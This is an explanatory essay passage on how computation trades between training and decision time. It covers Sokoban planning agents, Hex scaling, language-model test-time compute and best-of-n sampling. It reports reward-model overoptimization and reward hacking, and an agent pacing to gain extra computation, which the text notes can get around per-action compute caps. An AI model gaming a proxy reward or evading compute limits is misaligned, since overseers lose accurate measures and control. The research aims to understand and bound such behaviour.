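Leela's networks learned to copy the results of tree searches. This training may have favoured look-ahead, an internal procedure that reproduces part of the search. The agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, did not learn from search results.

In Sokoban, a player moves through a grid with walls and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on Sokoban levels with model-free reinforcement learning. The network learned from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game or a planning algorithm.

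It is a recurrent network, which means it keeps an internal state from one step to the next. It also updates that state several times before each move. With three updates, called ticks, the new state is

$$s_t = f_\theta(f_\theta(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t),$$

where $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the board and $f_\theta$ is a stack of three layers. The state has the same layout as the board, so each square has its own set of activations. After a billion training steps, this network solved 99% of the ordinary test levels, while a large network without recurrence solved 96%.

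Guez and colleagues then held the agent still for up to 10 steps at the start of a level. During those steps it received the same picture and could only update its state. On a set of medium-difficulty levels, it solved about 5% more. A simpler recurrent network, whose state did not follow the layout of the board, showed no such gain.

They also compared a deeper version of the network with an explicit tree search guided by a smaller one. On the hardest levels, the deeper network alone solved 80% in less than 48 minutes. The tree search again did better, solving 94%, but it took 10 hours, at least 12 times as long.

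### How the plans form and change

A gain from extra time suggests planning but does not show how the network uses that time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained an agent of the same design and looked for plans in its activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square in one layer. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

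During the first steps of a level, the routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at once. In some levels, a short route appeared first, then a longer one replaced it because a wall or another box made the short one impossible. In others, the plan changed which box would go to which target. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks, the arrows became better predictions of what it would later do.

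They then changed the plans directly, in levels with a short and a long route where the agent normally takes the short one. To steer it onto the long one, they added the probe's direction vectors to the activations, marking the short route as unused and pointing the agent or box towards the long one. In the last layer, this worked in 98.8% of trials for the agent's route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random vectors of similar size. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra steps.

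Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another copy with about 1.29 million weights. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Six extra steps of computation at the start raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, but the rate dipped slightly with more than 16 extra steps. The gain was larger on levels with longer solutions. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The median training level takes 30 steps to solve, so six more steps add about a fifth to the computation.

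### Pacing for more computation

The agent often walks in a small loop at the start of a level without touching a box, even though each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether it does this to gain computation before a push it cannot undo. On hard levels, the agent's plans were worse than usual when a loop began, and their accuracy then improved 60% faster per step than at similar times outside loops.

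Six forced steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents replaced much of their pacing with standing still, but the total number of steps spent on the two hardly changed. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post on this research, adds that when the network has time to spare, it finds a solution first and then carries it out straight away.

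Training rewarded pacing because finishing a level is worth 10 points, much more than a few wasted steps lose. The agent has a fixed amount of computation per step, so it learned to get more computation by taking more steps. A cap on computation per action may therefore not limit the computation behind an important decision. The cap would have to cover the total computation over all the steps before the irreversible push.

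### Competing routes in the Sokoban network

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found plans inside the network but no clear evidence of search. They could not find a stored value for each plan, and the benefit of extra steps did not match the number of positions that a standard search algorithm had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not compare several plans and choose the best.

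Their later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which studied the weights themselves, weakens that conclusion. Each square has 32 activations per layer, one per channel, and many channels represent movement in one direction. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The researchers call these path channels and could read the plan from them without a probe. Resetting the 59 path channels at each step, so that they could not carry a plan forward, cut the success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

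The planning procedure works as follows:

1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of route next to them.
2. Other weights extend each piece by a square or so at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the route and erase its last few steps. Another route can then grow in its place.
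4. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, and one took over within a couple of steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which the routes suppress each other, both stayed active. Candidates therefore compete inside this network, as the 2024 definition of search requires. The comparison is crude, however, because the network tends to take the shorter route only because that one connects a box to a target first, and does not seem to add up the length of each route. The researchers could exploit this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

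They also used this knowledge to make the network work on larger boards. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where routes are short. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 kept longer routes stable and let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, which it could not have done using stored solutions to small levels.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Their evidence is unusually detailed, and they found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they trained separately. But the evidence comes from one small game and from an architecture whose state is laid out like the board, which makes route-building easy to learn.

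### Stored answers and stored procedures

In Millidge's terms, a learned policy is amortized, but the mapping it has learned can include a procedure that works on the current problem. The Sokoban network learned a way to build and compare routes, which the agent runs on every new level. The procedure in Leela's network is less well understood, and learned preferences sometimes override it.

Leela's policy uses the same amount of computation for every position, one pass through 15 layers, whether the answer is obvious or requires a long calculation. The Sokoban network can continue a plan from one step to the next, so a move that needs only three ticks may carry out a plan that took 30 ticks to form. Guez and colleagues describe this planning as "amortised over many steps". They use the word in a different sense, because this computation happens while the agent plays.

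This makes some measures of effort unreliable even before accounting for training. Counting the positions a search program examines would give zero for both networks, although both represent future moves and, in one, candidate routes compete. Counting arithmetic operations would include the internal planning but could not separate it from recognizing a familiar pattern, because a pass through Leela's network takes the same number of operations either way.

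## Hex: how much training replaces how much search

In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones used the board game Hex to measure how much search a designer could save by training a network for longer. The chess ratings do not show this because they compare finished networks with and without search. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The game cannot end in a draw.

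Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots at different stages of training. Like AlphaGo Zero, these models learn from their own searches. Programs can play Hex perfectly on boards this small, so Jones could anchor the Elo ratings to perfect play. The snapshots played with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. A tree with one node contains only the current position, so the program plays its policy's move without looking ahead.

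Snapshots with more training needed less search to play equally well. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program could do with about one fifteenth of the compute per move, and this continued down to a single node. If $T$ is the training compute and $t$ the per-decision compute, programs of equal strength lie on the curve

$$t = k\,T^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \log_{10} 15 \approx 1.18,$$

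where $k$ is larger for stronger play. At this rate, and if every evaluation cost the same, about 200 times more training would replace a search of 512 nodes with a single evaluation.

Jones had expected the same amount of computation to improve play much more at decision time than in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation was that a search has to find a good answer for only one position, while training has to improve the answers for the whole distribution of positions. Amos's two equations express the same difference.

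The exchange rate relates ratios, so the absolute amounts of compute can be very different. Suppose training took $10^{15}$ operations and each move takes $10^7$. Increasing training tenfold would add $9 \times 10^{15}$ operations and save about 9.3 million per move. The program would have to play almost a billion moves before the savings matched the extra training.

### The cheapest way to reach a given strength

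A designer who knows how many decisions a program will make can work out how much training is worth buying. For $D$ decisions at a fixed strength, the total compute is

$$C(T) = T + D\,t = T + D\,k\,T^{-\alpha}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$1 - \alpha D k\,T^{-\alpha-1} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \alpha D k\,T^{-\alpha} = \alpha D\,t \approx 1.18\,D\,t.$$

When total compute is at its minimum, training therefore uses about 54% of it and the later decisions use the other 46%. The training compute per decision is then 1.18 times the compute spent making that decision.

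Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the same result in a more general form. If multiplying training compute by $10^{\beta}$ lets the designer divide inference compute, the compute used to run the trained model, by $10^{\alpha}$, then the plan that uses the least total compute puts a fraction $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ of it into training. Training and inference compute would differ by more than a factor of ten only if one exponent were more than ten times the other, and Epoch AI found no evidence of such a large difference.

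Total compute is fairly flat near its minimum. At the Hex rate, training twice as long as the optimum, and searching correspondingly less, uses about 28% more compute in total. Training half as long uses about 31% more. Even designers who care about total compute could therefore end up some way from an even split.

Solving for $T$ shows that the best amount of training grows with the number of expected decisions $D$ as $D^{0.46}$, while the compute per decision falls as $D^{-0.54}$. A designer who expects 100 times more decisions should train about 8 times as much and search about 12 times less at each decision. The two programs would play equally well, but a measure of effort based on compute per decision would be about 12 times lower for one of them because its designer expected more use.

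This calculation assumes a designer who wants to reach a certain strength with the least total compute, whereas DeepMind wanted AlphaGo Zero to be as strong as possible. Its 40-day training run used about 9 trillion evaluations. If Go had the same exchange rate as Hex, that much training would minimize total compute for a program that was going to play about 5 billion moves with 1,600 evaluations each, nearly as many moves as AlphaGo Zero played against itself in training.

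### Where the Hex rate stops holding

A program that already uses one network evaluation per move has no search left to remove. More training can still make it stronger, but reducing its compute per move requires a smaller network.

Search also can no longer replace training near perfect play, because a network that always finds the best move gains nothing from search. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated for Epoch AI in 2023 that Monte Carlo tree search lets designers trade a factor of up to about 40 in training compute against a similar factor in inference compute, but that this range suddenly shrinks to nothing as a model approaches perfect performance.

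Other games may have different rates. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game about lining up five pieces on a board whose quarters rotate. They measured how strength grows with training compute. An agent trained with compute $C_i$ can expect a share of the points against one trained with $C_j$ equal to

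$$\frac{1}{1 + (C_j/C_i)^{\alpha_C}}.$$

Neumann and Gros found an exponent $\alpha_C$ of 0.55 in both games, but calculated about 1.3 from Jones's Hex results. An agent with twice its opponent's training compute would therefore score about 59% in Connect Four and 71% in Hex. Neumann and Gros do not know why the exponents differ. The games are different, and Jones made larger networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width.

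The Connect Four experiments did not measure how much extra search adds, so $\alpha_C$ alone does not give an exchange rate between training and search. If search were as useful in Connect Four as in Hex, ten times as much training would reduce the search needed by only a factor of about three, and the plan that used the least total compute would use a third of it for training.

More computation can even make a program worse. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that agents for checkers and Oware, a game about capturing seeds, improved with network size up to a point and then got weaker. In both games, players remove pieces until few are left, so the same simple endings appear often in the training data. The largest Oware networks learned these endings better than smaller networks did, but lost some of what they had learned about openings. This was a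 poor use of their capacity, because search without a network can solve an ending with few possible moves, but an opening has far too many continuations to solve this way.

### Exchange rates for language models

Language models can also use more compute at decision time, for example by writing out their reasoning or by producing many answers and choosing one. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how far several techniques could shift compute between training and inference. Epoch AI reproduces their ranges, from which the last two columns follow as averages over each range:

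| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Inference compute replaced by 10× training | Cheapest share for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 40× | 40× | 10× | 50% |
| Pruning (removing weights from a network) | about 10× | about 10× | 10× | 50% |
| Smaller model, more training data | 16× | 5× | 4× | 37% |
| Many answers, cheap to check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 100× | 67% |
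| Many answers, expensive to check | 10× | 28× | 28× | 59% |

The rates differ by a factor of about 26, but the training share that minimizes total compute stays between roughly a third and two thirds. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that each technique can save about a factor of ten in training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than a factor of ten in the other. The large range for answers that are easy to check applies to tasks such as writing a program that must pass automatic tests, where a model can keep trying until something works.

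Epoch AI checked its prediction against a figure from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had said that the company's models generated about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Training a model at the time took on the order of 10 trillion tokens, and each took about three times as much compute as a generated token, so training used roughly as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. That is close to the yearly total, although the estimate ignores differences between the models OpenAI was running.

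Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested whether a small model with more inference can match a larger one. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 model on 500 competition mathematics problems. In one method, the model revised its own answers. In another, a second model scored the steps of a solution and guided a search through possible solutions. They compared the results with those of a model with about 14 times as many parameters that answered once, without either method.

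To make the comparison fair, they gave both sides the same total compute. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $6N$ operations per training token and $2N$ per generated token. If the larger model has $M$ times as many parameters and trains on the same data, the small one can multiply its inference compute by

$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}\,(M-1),$$

where the two $D$s are the numbers of tokens in training and in use. Snell and colleagues tried three workloads. With 0.16 inference tokens per training token, the small model could use about 258 times its ordinary inference compute. With 0.79 it could use 63 times, and with 22 only 16 times.

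The small model usually did better than the larger one on easy and medium problems with a light workload, but not on hard problems or under the heavy workload. On the hardest problems, extra inference helped very little at any budget. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute are not exchangeable one for one.

Their result makes the small model look somewhat better than it is. They chose the best method for each level of difficulty and estimated difficulty from 2,048 answers to each problem, but didn't count the compute used to generate those answers. The larger model could probably also have improved with some extra inference.

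The newest estimate for released models is close to the Hex rate, at least when counted in tokens. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) asked whether limits on training compute would still restrict AI capabilities if developers compensated with more inference (*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). On GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million inference tokens to score 70%, compared with 111,300 for the models with more training. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

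The gap in compute is smaller than the gap in tokens, because a model with ten times the training compute is usually larger and uses more compute per token. If it had about three times as many parameters, the smaller model's 14 times as many tokens would take between four and five times the compute. The comparison also averages the ten best models at each level, which differ in release date and training method as well as in compute, whereas Jones could vary training and search within one family of programs.

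### Choosing training and inference together

Developers who expect heavy use can save compute by training a smaller model for longer. The usual starting point is the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. It gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute but ignores the compute needed to run it. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) calculates that a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model, and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use, would save 17% of the total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data.

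Developers have moved far in this direction. Google trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens, or about 890 per parameter. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the typical size of new models relative to the Chinchilla recommendation falls by about 42% a year. A smaller model uses less compute per token, so more of the computation behind each token it produces happened in training.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the calculation to models that answer each question many times. They chose the number of parameters $N$, training tokens $D$ and answers $k$ to maximize accuracy subject to

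$$6ND \le C_{\text{train}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2Nk \le C_{\text{inf}}.$$

A smaller model can train on more data and try more often. A question counted as solved if any of the $k$ answers was right. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$, which rises quickly with $k$ at first when $p$ is not too small.

Roberts and colleagues tested this on 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. On a task of predicting the last word of a passage, the best Chinchilla-style model had 455 million parameters and solved 27.3%. A 37-million-parameter model with the same training and inference budgets solved 49.9%. The inference budget allowed about 27 attempts with the small model and about two with the larger one. The small model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, more than 150 times the usual recommendation. Small, heavily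 trained models did better on all eight tasks, and they kept their lead on the three tasks where the researchers trained the models further.

The scoring favours repeated attempts, since someone using the model would still have to find the right answer among the 27. The models are also tiny by current standards and could barely do some of the tasks. The better one solved 0.14% of one set of school science questions. Roberts and colleagues also fixed the two budgets separately, so their results show how to use each one but not how much of one would replace a given amount of the other.

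That rate may change as training goes on. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyses a simplified linear model in which error falls as $k^{-\beta}$ over a practical range of $k$ attempts. The effective exponent $\beta$ rises with the amount of training data, so models trained on more data gain more from each additional attempt. A fixed exchange rate like the one in Hex would at best describe part of the range.

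Designers can also build extra inference into the network itself. A looped model runs the same layers more than once for each token, much as the Sokoban network does for each move. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) compares looped models with matching models without loops and measures how much more data the unlooped models need to match them. At 0.8 billion parameters, the unlooped model needed 1.10 times as much data after 1.5 billion tokens and 1.18 times as much after 5 billion. Training the looped model took 1.16 times as many arithmetic operations and 1.19 times as long, so by 5 billion tokens the data savings roughly offset the extra training computation. Looping also adds computation for every token the model produces in use.

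### Tasks where one cannot replace the other

Using extra inference to generate more answers rarely helps if a model almost never produces a correct one, and even a correct answer may not help if nothing can recognize it. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a mathematical model of a system that scores several answers and picks one. In this model, extra inference beats extra training data when the scoring is good and the task is easy enough, and its advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

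Written reasoning also helps some tasks much more than others. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares models trained to write out their reasoning with models trained to answer directly. The reasoning models wrote 7 to 15 times as much as direct models of the same size. On open-ended questions, they matched or came close to the best accuracy available for their inference compute. On multiple-choice questions, they fell well behind, and a larger direct model was usually a better use of compute. Counting training compute alone, direct models were better at every size tested. On open-ended mathematics, a direct model with 7 billion parameters performed about as well as a reasoning model with 1.5 billion and took 1.6 times less compute to train.

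In translation, more reasoning does not always improve the result. *The Price of Reasoning* (2026) trained versions of the Qwen3.5 model to translate, some with written reasoning and some without, and then let both kinds reason while translating about 18,100 test sentences. Training with reasoning led the 4-billion-parameter model to produce 8.08 million tokens, less than half the 19.85 million produced by the version trained without it, and to score about one percentage point higher.

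On difficult benchmarks, models with more training also gain more from additional inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token. The smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks that it already handled fairly well.

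In every release period in Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped rising beyond some number of inference tokens, and in most periods the models that used the most tokens did not score highest. If a model's scores level off below those of a better-trained model, more inference of the same kind will not close the gap.

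## Choosing the best of n answers, at run time or in training

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores each answer, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Developers train the reward model, a second network, on human comparisons of pairs of answers so that it gives higher scores to answers people prefer, and its score is the proxy in this case.

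In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave a language model the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The reward model selected "A sponge" from 10 drafts, but from 100 it selected a description of a tornado, which it scored much higher.

Developers can also train the language model so that its first draft resembles the answer this selection would have picked. The selection can therefore happen at run time, which is direct optimization, or in training, which is amortized optimization.

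### How far the choice moves the answers

Selection makes high-scoring answers more common and low-scoring ones rarer. Researchers usually measure the size of this shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $\pi_n(y)$ the probability that best-of-n returns it, the divergence is

$$D(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_n}\left[\log \frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

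With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical.

A short calculation gives its value for best-of-n. Let $u$ be the share of the model's possible answers, weighted by probability, that score lower than a given answer. For a single draft, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n drafts falls below a level $u$ only if all n of them do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

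$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This comes to 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000, so about 62 times as many drafts move the distribution only about three times as far.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 is the better answer. As n grows, best-of-n returns 1 nearly every time, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

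The formula above is wrong here because it assumes the model never writes the same draft twice. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, it overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For n = 16, the error is below 0.01 nats if every answer has a probability below about 1 in 48,000. Long answers easily meet that condition, but short ones such as "A sponge" may not.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that the selected answer beats a fresh draft from the original model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, as judged by the reward model. This limit is 94% for n = 16 and 99.9% for n = 1,000.

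### Training one draft to imitate the choice

Best-of-n takes about n times as much computation as a single answer. It also adds a delay, since the reward model can only compare finished drafts. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) gives this delay as a reason to distill the selection for live voice conversations, where a program has to start speaking before it has written its whole reply.

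Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, worked out what such a model has to learn. Let $p(y)$ be the share of the original model's answers that score no higher than $y$. When repeated drafts are rare, best-of-n returns $y$ with probability

$$\pi_n(y) \approx n\,\pi(y)\,p(y)^{n-1}.$$

Best-of-16 makes an answer at the median ($p = 0.5$) about 2,000 times rarer and an answer near the top almost 16 times as common.

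The same distribution solves a version of the training problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers adjust a model's weights to raise its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Sessa and colleagues showed that best-of-n is the optimal policy when the reward is essentially $\log p(y)$ and the penalty has weight $1/(n-1)$, so a larger n corresponds to a weaker penalty. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) found essentially the same equivalence in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*.

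There are two natural ways to train a model towards $\pi_n$. One is to train it on the selected answers, which makes it cover all of them but can spread its probability too widely. The other is to reward its own drafts according to their rank, which concentrates its probability on good answers but can leave it producing very few different ones. Sessa and colleagues got the best results on a summarization task by weighting the two objectives equally.

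They also avoided choosing a large n in advance. Taking the best of two answers, each already the best of two, is the same as taking the best of four. If a model could copy best-of-2 perfectly, ten rounds of copying would turn it into best-of-1,024. The program never compares more than a few drafts at once. AlphaGo Zero's training loop accumulated gains in a similar way.

The practical version, J-BOND, compares the model with an anchor, a slowly moving average of the model's earlier weights. For each prompt, the model generates one draft and the anchor generates two. J-BOND trains the model towards the better of the anchor's drafts, and penalizes the model's draft by $\log 16$ if it scores below both. A draft of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is $\tfrac{1}{4}\log 16 = \log 2$, the same as under the ideal reward. Google used J-BOND to train several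 released models, including Gemma 1.1.

In the conference version of the paper, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) compared J-BOND with standard reinforcement learning on Gemma 7B. J-BOND scored 54.2% on a set of school mathematics problems, while standard reinforcement learning scored 45.4%. On difficult science questions, J-BOND scored 31.2% and standard reinforcement learning 26.6%. These figures come from the best snapshot of each method.

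### How closely one draft matches the best of n

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) compared trained models with actual best-of-n. Its method, vBoN, rewards a model for answers that rank highly among the original model's drafts. In one test, models summarized Reddit posts, with n set to 100. One reward model guided both selection and training, and a larger one judged the results.

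Actual best-of-100 had the highest win rates and average scores, and vBoN came closest among the trained models. Amini and colleagues print one post with its summaries and their scores:

| Method | Drafts per answer | Score from the second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 3.08 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 1 | 4.59 |
| vBoN | 1 | 6.79 |
| Best-of-100 | 100 | 9.18 |

On this post, vBoN achieved about 61% of the improvement from best-of-100 with one draft instead of 100. A single example is weak evidence about the average, but best-of-100 also did better than vBoN in the full results. Simply training on the selected answers worked poorly in another test, where models wrote positive film reviews.

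Most of vBoN's extra training compute goes into estimating how the original model's answers rank. For the film reviews, Amini and colleagues used 5,000 prompts and found about 200 drafts per prompt sufficient, or a million drafts in total. A model that replaces best-of-100 generates 99 fewer drafts per answer, so it would offset the million drafts after about 10,000 answers, not counting the fine-tuning itself.

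Distillation has been less reliable in robot control, where a value function scores possible actions. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) compares best-of-n with a policy that produces one action and learns directly from the value function. On one task, both eventually succeeded 96% of the time, though the trained policy learned more slowly. On another, best-of-n reached 91%, but no setting of the trained policy worked. On a set of puzzles, the trained policy peaked at about 30% and then declined, while best-of-n rose to 40%.

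*FASTER* (2026) reports that a policy trained to copy the best of n actions did much worse than a method that filters candidates at run time. The suggested cause is that the value function keeps changing during training, so the actions the policy should copy keep changing too. Language-model developers usually keep the reward model fixed, which avoids this problem.

A single round of distillation can at best match the selection it copies. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an alternative that keeps best-of-n at run time and trains the model to supply good drafts for it. Such a model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, because using the reward model to select among near-identical drafts brings little improvement.

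### Over-optimizing the reward model

A higher score is useful only while it goes with better answers. Gao and colleagues measured when higher scores stop going with better answers, both for selection at run time and for reinforcement learning. Human judgments would have cost too much at the scale they needed, so they instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model.

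Gao and colleagues used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d = \sqrt{D}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores followed two curves:

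$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that value, where the divergence is four times what it was at the peak and the answers are no better than the original model's. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

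Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores remained useful under more optimization. A larger language model gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same divergence.

The riddle is a noisy example of the same effect. From the sponge answer to the tornado answer, the proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000 drafts, the answer with the highest proxy score described a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. The curves are smooth only when averaged over many questions.

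Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. The gold score would then keep rising at half the rate of the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may be trained on data in which longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

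### Why KL divergence cannot compare the two methods

Gao and colleagues warn against using the KL divergence to compare different methods of optimization, though it may seem suited to measuring effort because it depends on how the answers change and not on where the computation took place. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and also to over-optimize.

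Best-of-n only selects from what the original model already writes, so its divergence from that model grows slowly, roughly with $\log n$. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence is unrelated to the reward. For example, a model could change its punctuation habits and move far from the original without gaining any score. A small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot with little divergence.

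The two methods look more alike when compared by proxy score. Reinforcement learning initially needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. The proxy score has the advantage that both methods optimize it, but it only works for comparing systems that share a proxy.

### Results since 2022

Quality also rises and then falls in methods that train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with another language model, GPT-4, judging quality.

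Newer models still over-optimize at run time. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n increased, but it kept improving when drafts were scored more pessimistically. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tested 2 to 48 drafts on a broad set of exam questions. Accuracy began to drop while the average reward was still rising, so even a few dozen drafts can be too many.

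A simple remedy is soft best-of-n, which picks a draft at random, with better odds for higher scores, much like the quantilizer described earlier. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on robot controllers with 75 candidate actions. Moderate settings did better than always taking the top score, but no setting was best on every measure. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) gives a variant that provably prevents this kind of failure, but warns that it may be too cautious in practice.

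How much optimization a proxy can withstand depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain $\Delta$ from $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit. More data can, but with $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 37%.

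Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 drafts per prompt. The highest true gain grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as the theory predicts. The fit was almost equally good for best-of-n and for exponential tilting, which gives each draft a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score. Tilting is an idealized form of reinforcement learning. They applied it by reweighting existing drafts instead of training a new policy, so the experiment leaves out any errors that training would add.

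### The same pressure from a single draft

If a distilled model gave every answer with the same probability as best-of-n selection does, its average proxy score and average true quality would also be the same, including any loss from over-optimization. But it would use n times less compute per decision and wouldn't need to run a reward model. Measured by per-decision compute, the optimization would seem to have almost disappeared.

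Distillation is imperfect in practice, and Amini and colleagues' results suggest that the trained model usually scores somewhat lower. Even so, the pressure on the proxy is much closer to that of picking the best of 100 drafts than you would expect from a hundredfold drop in compute.

Training compute isn't a good measure of optimization pressure either. In vBoN, n is a parameter of the training objective, so raising it from 10 to 100 creates a much stronger preference for high scores without requiring more drafts. Estimates of the very top ranks do become less reliable, since about 200 drafts are too few to identify which answers belong to the top thousandth.

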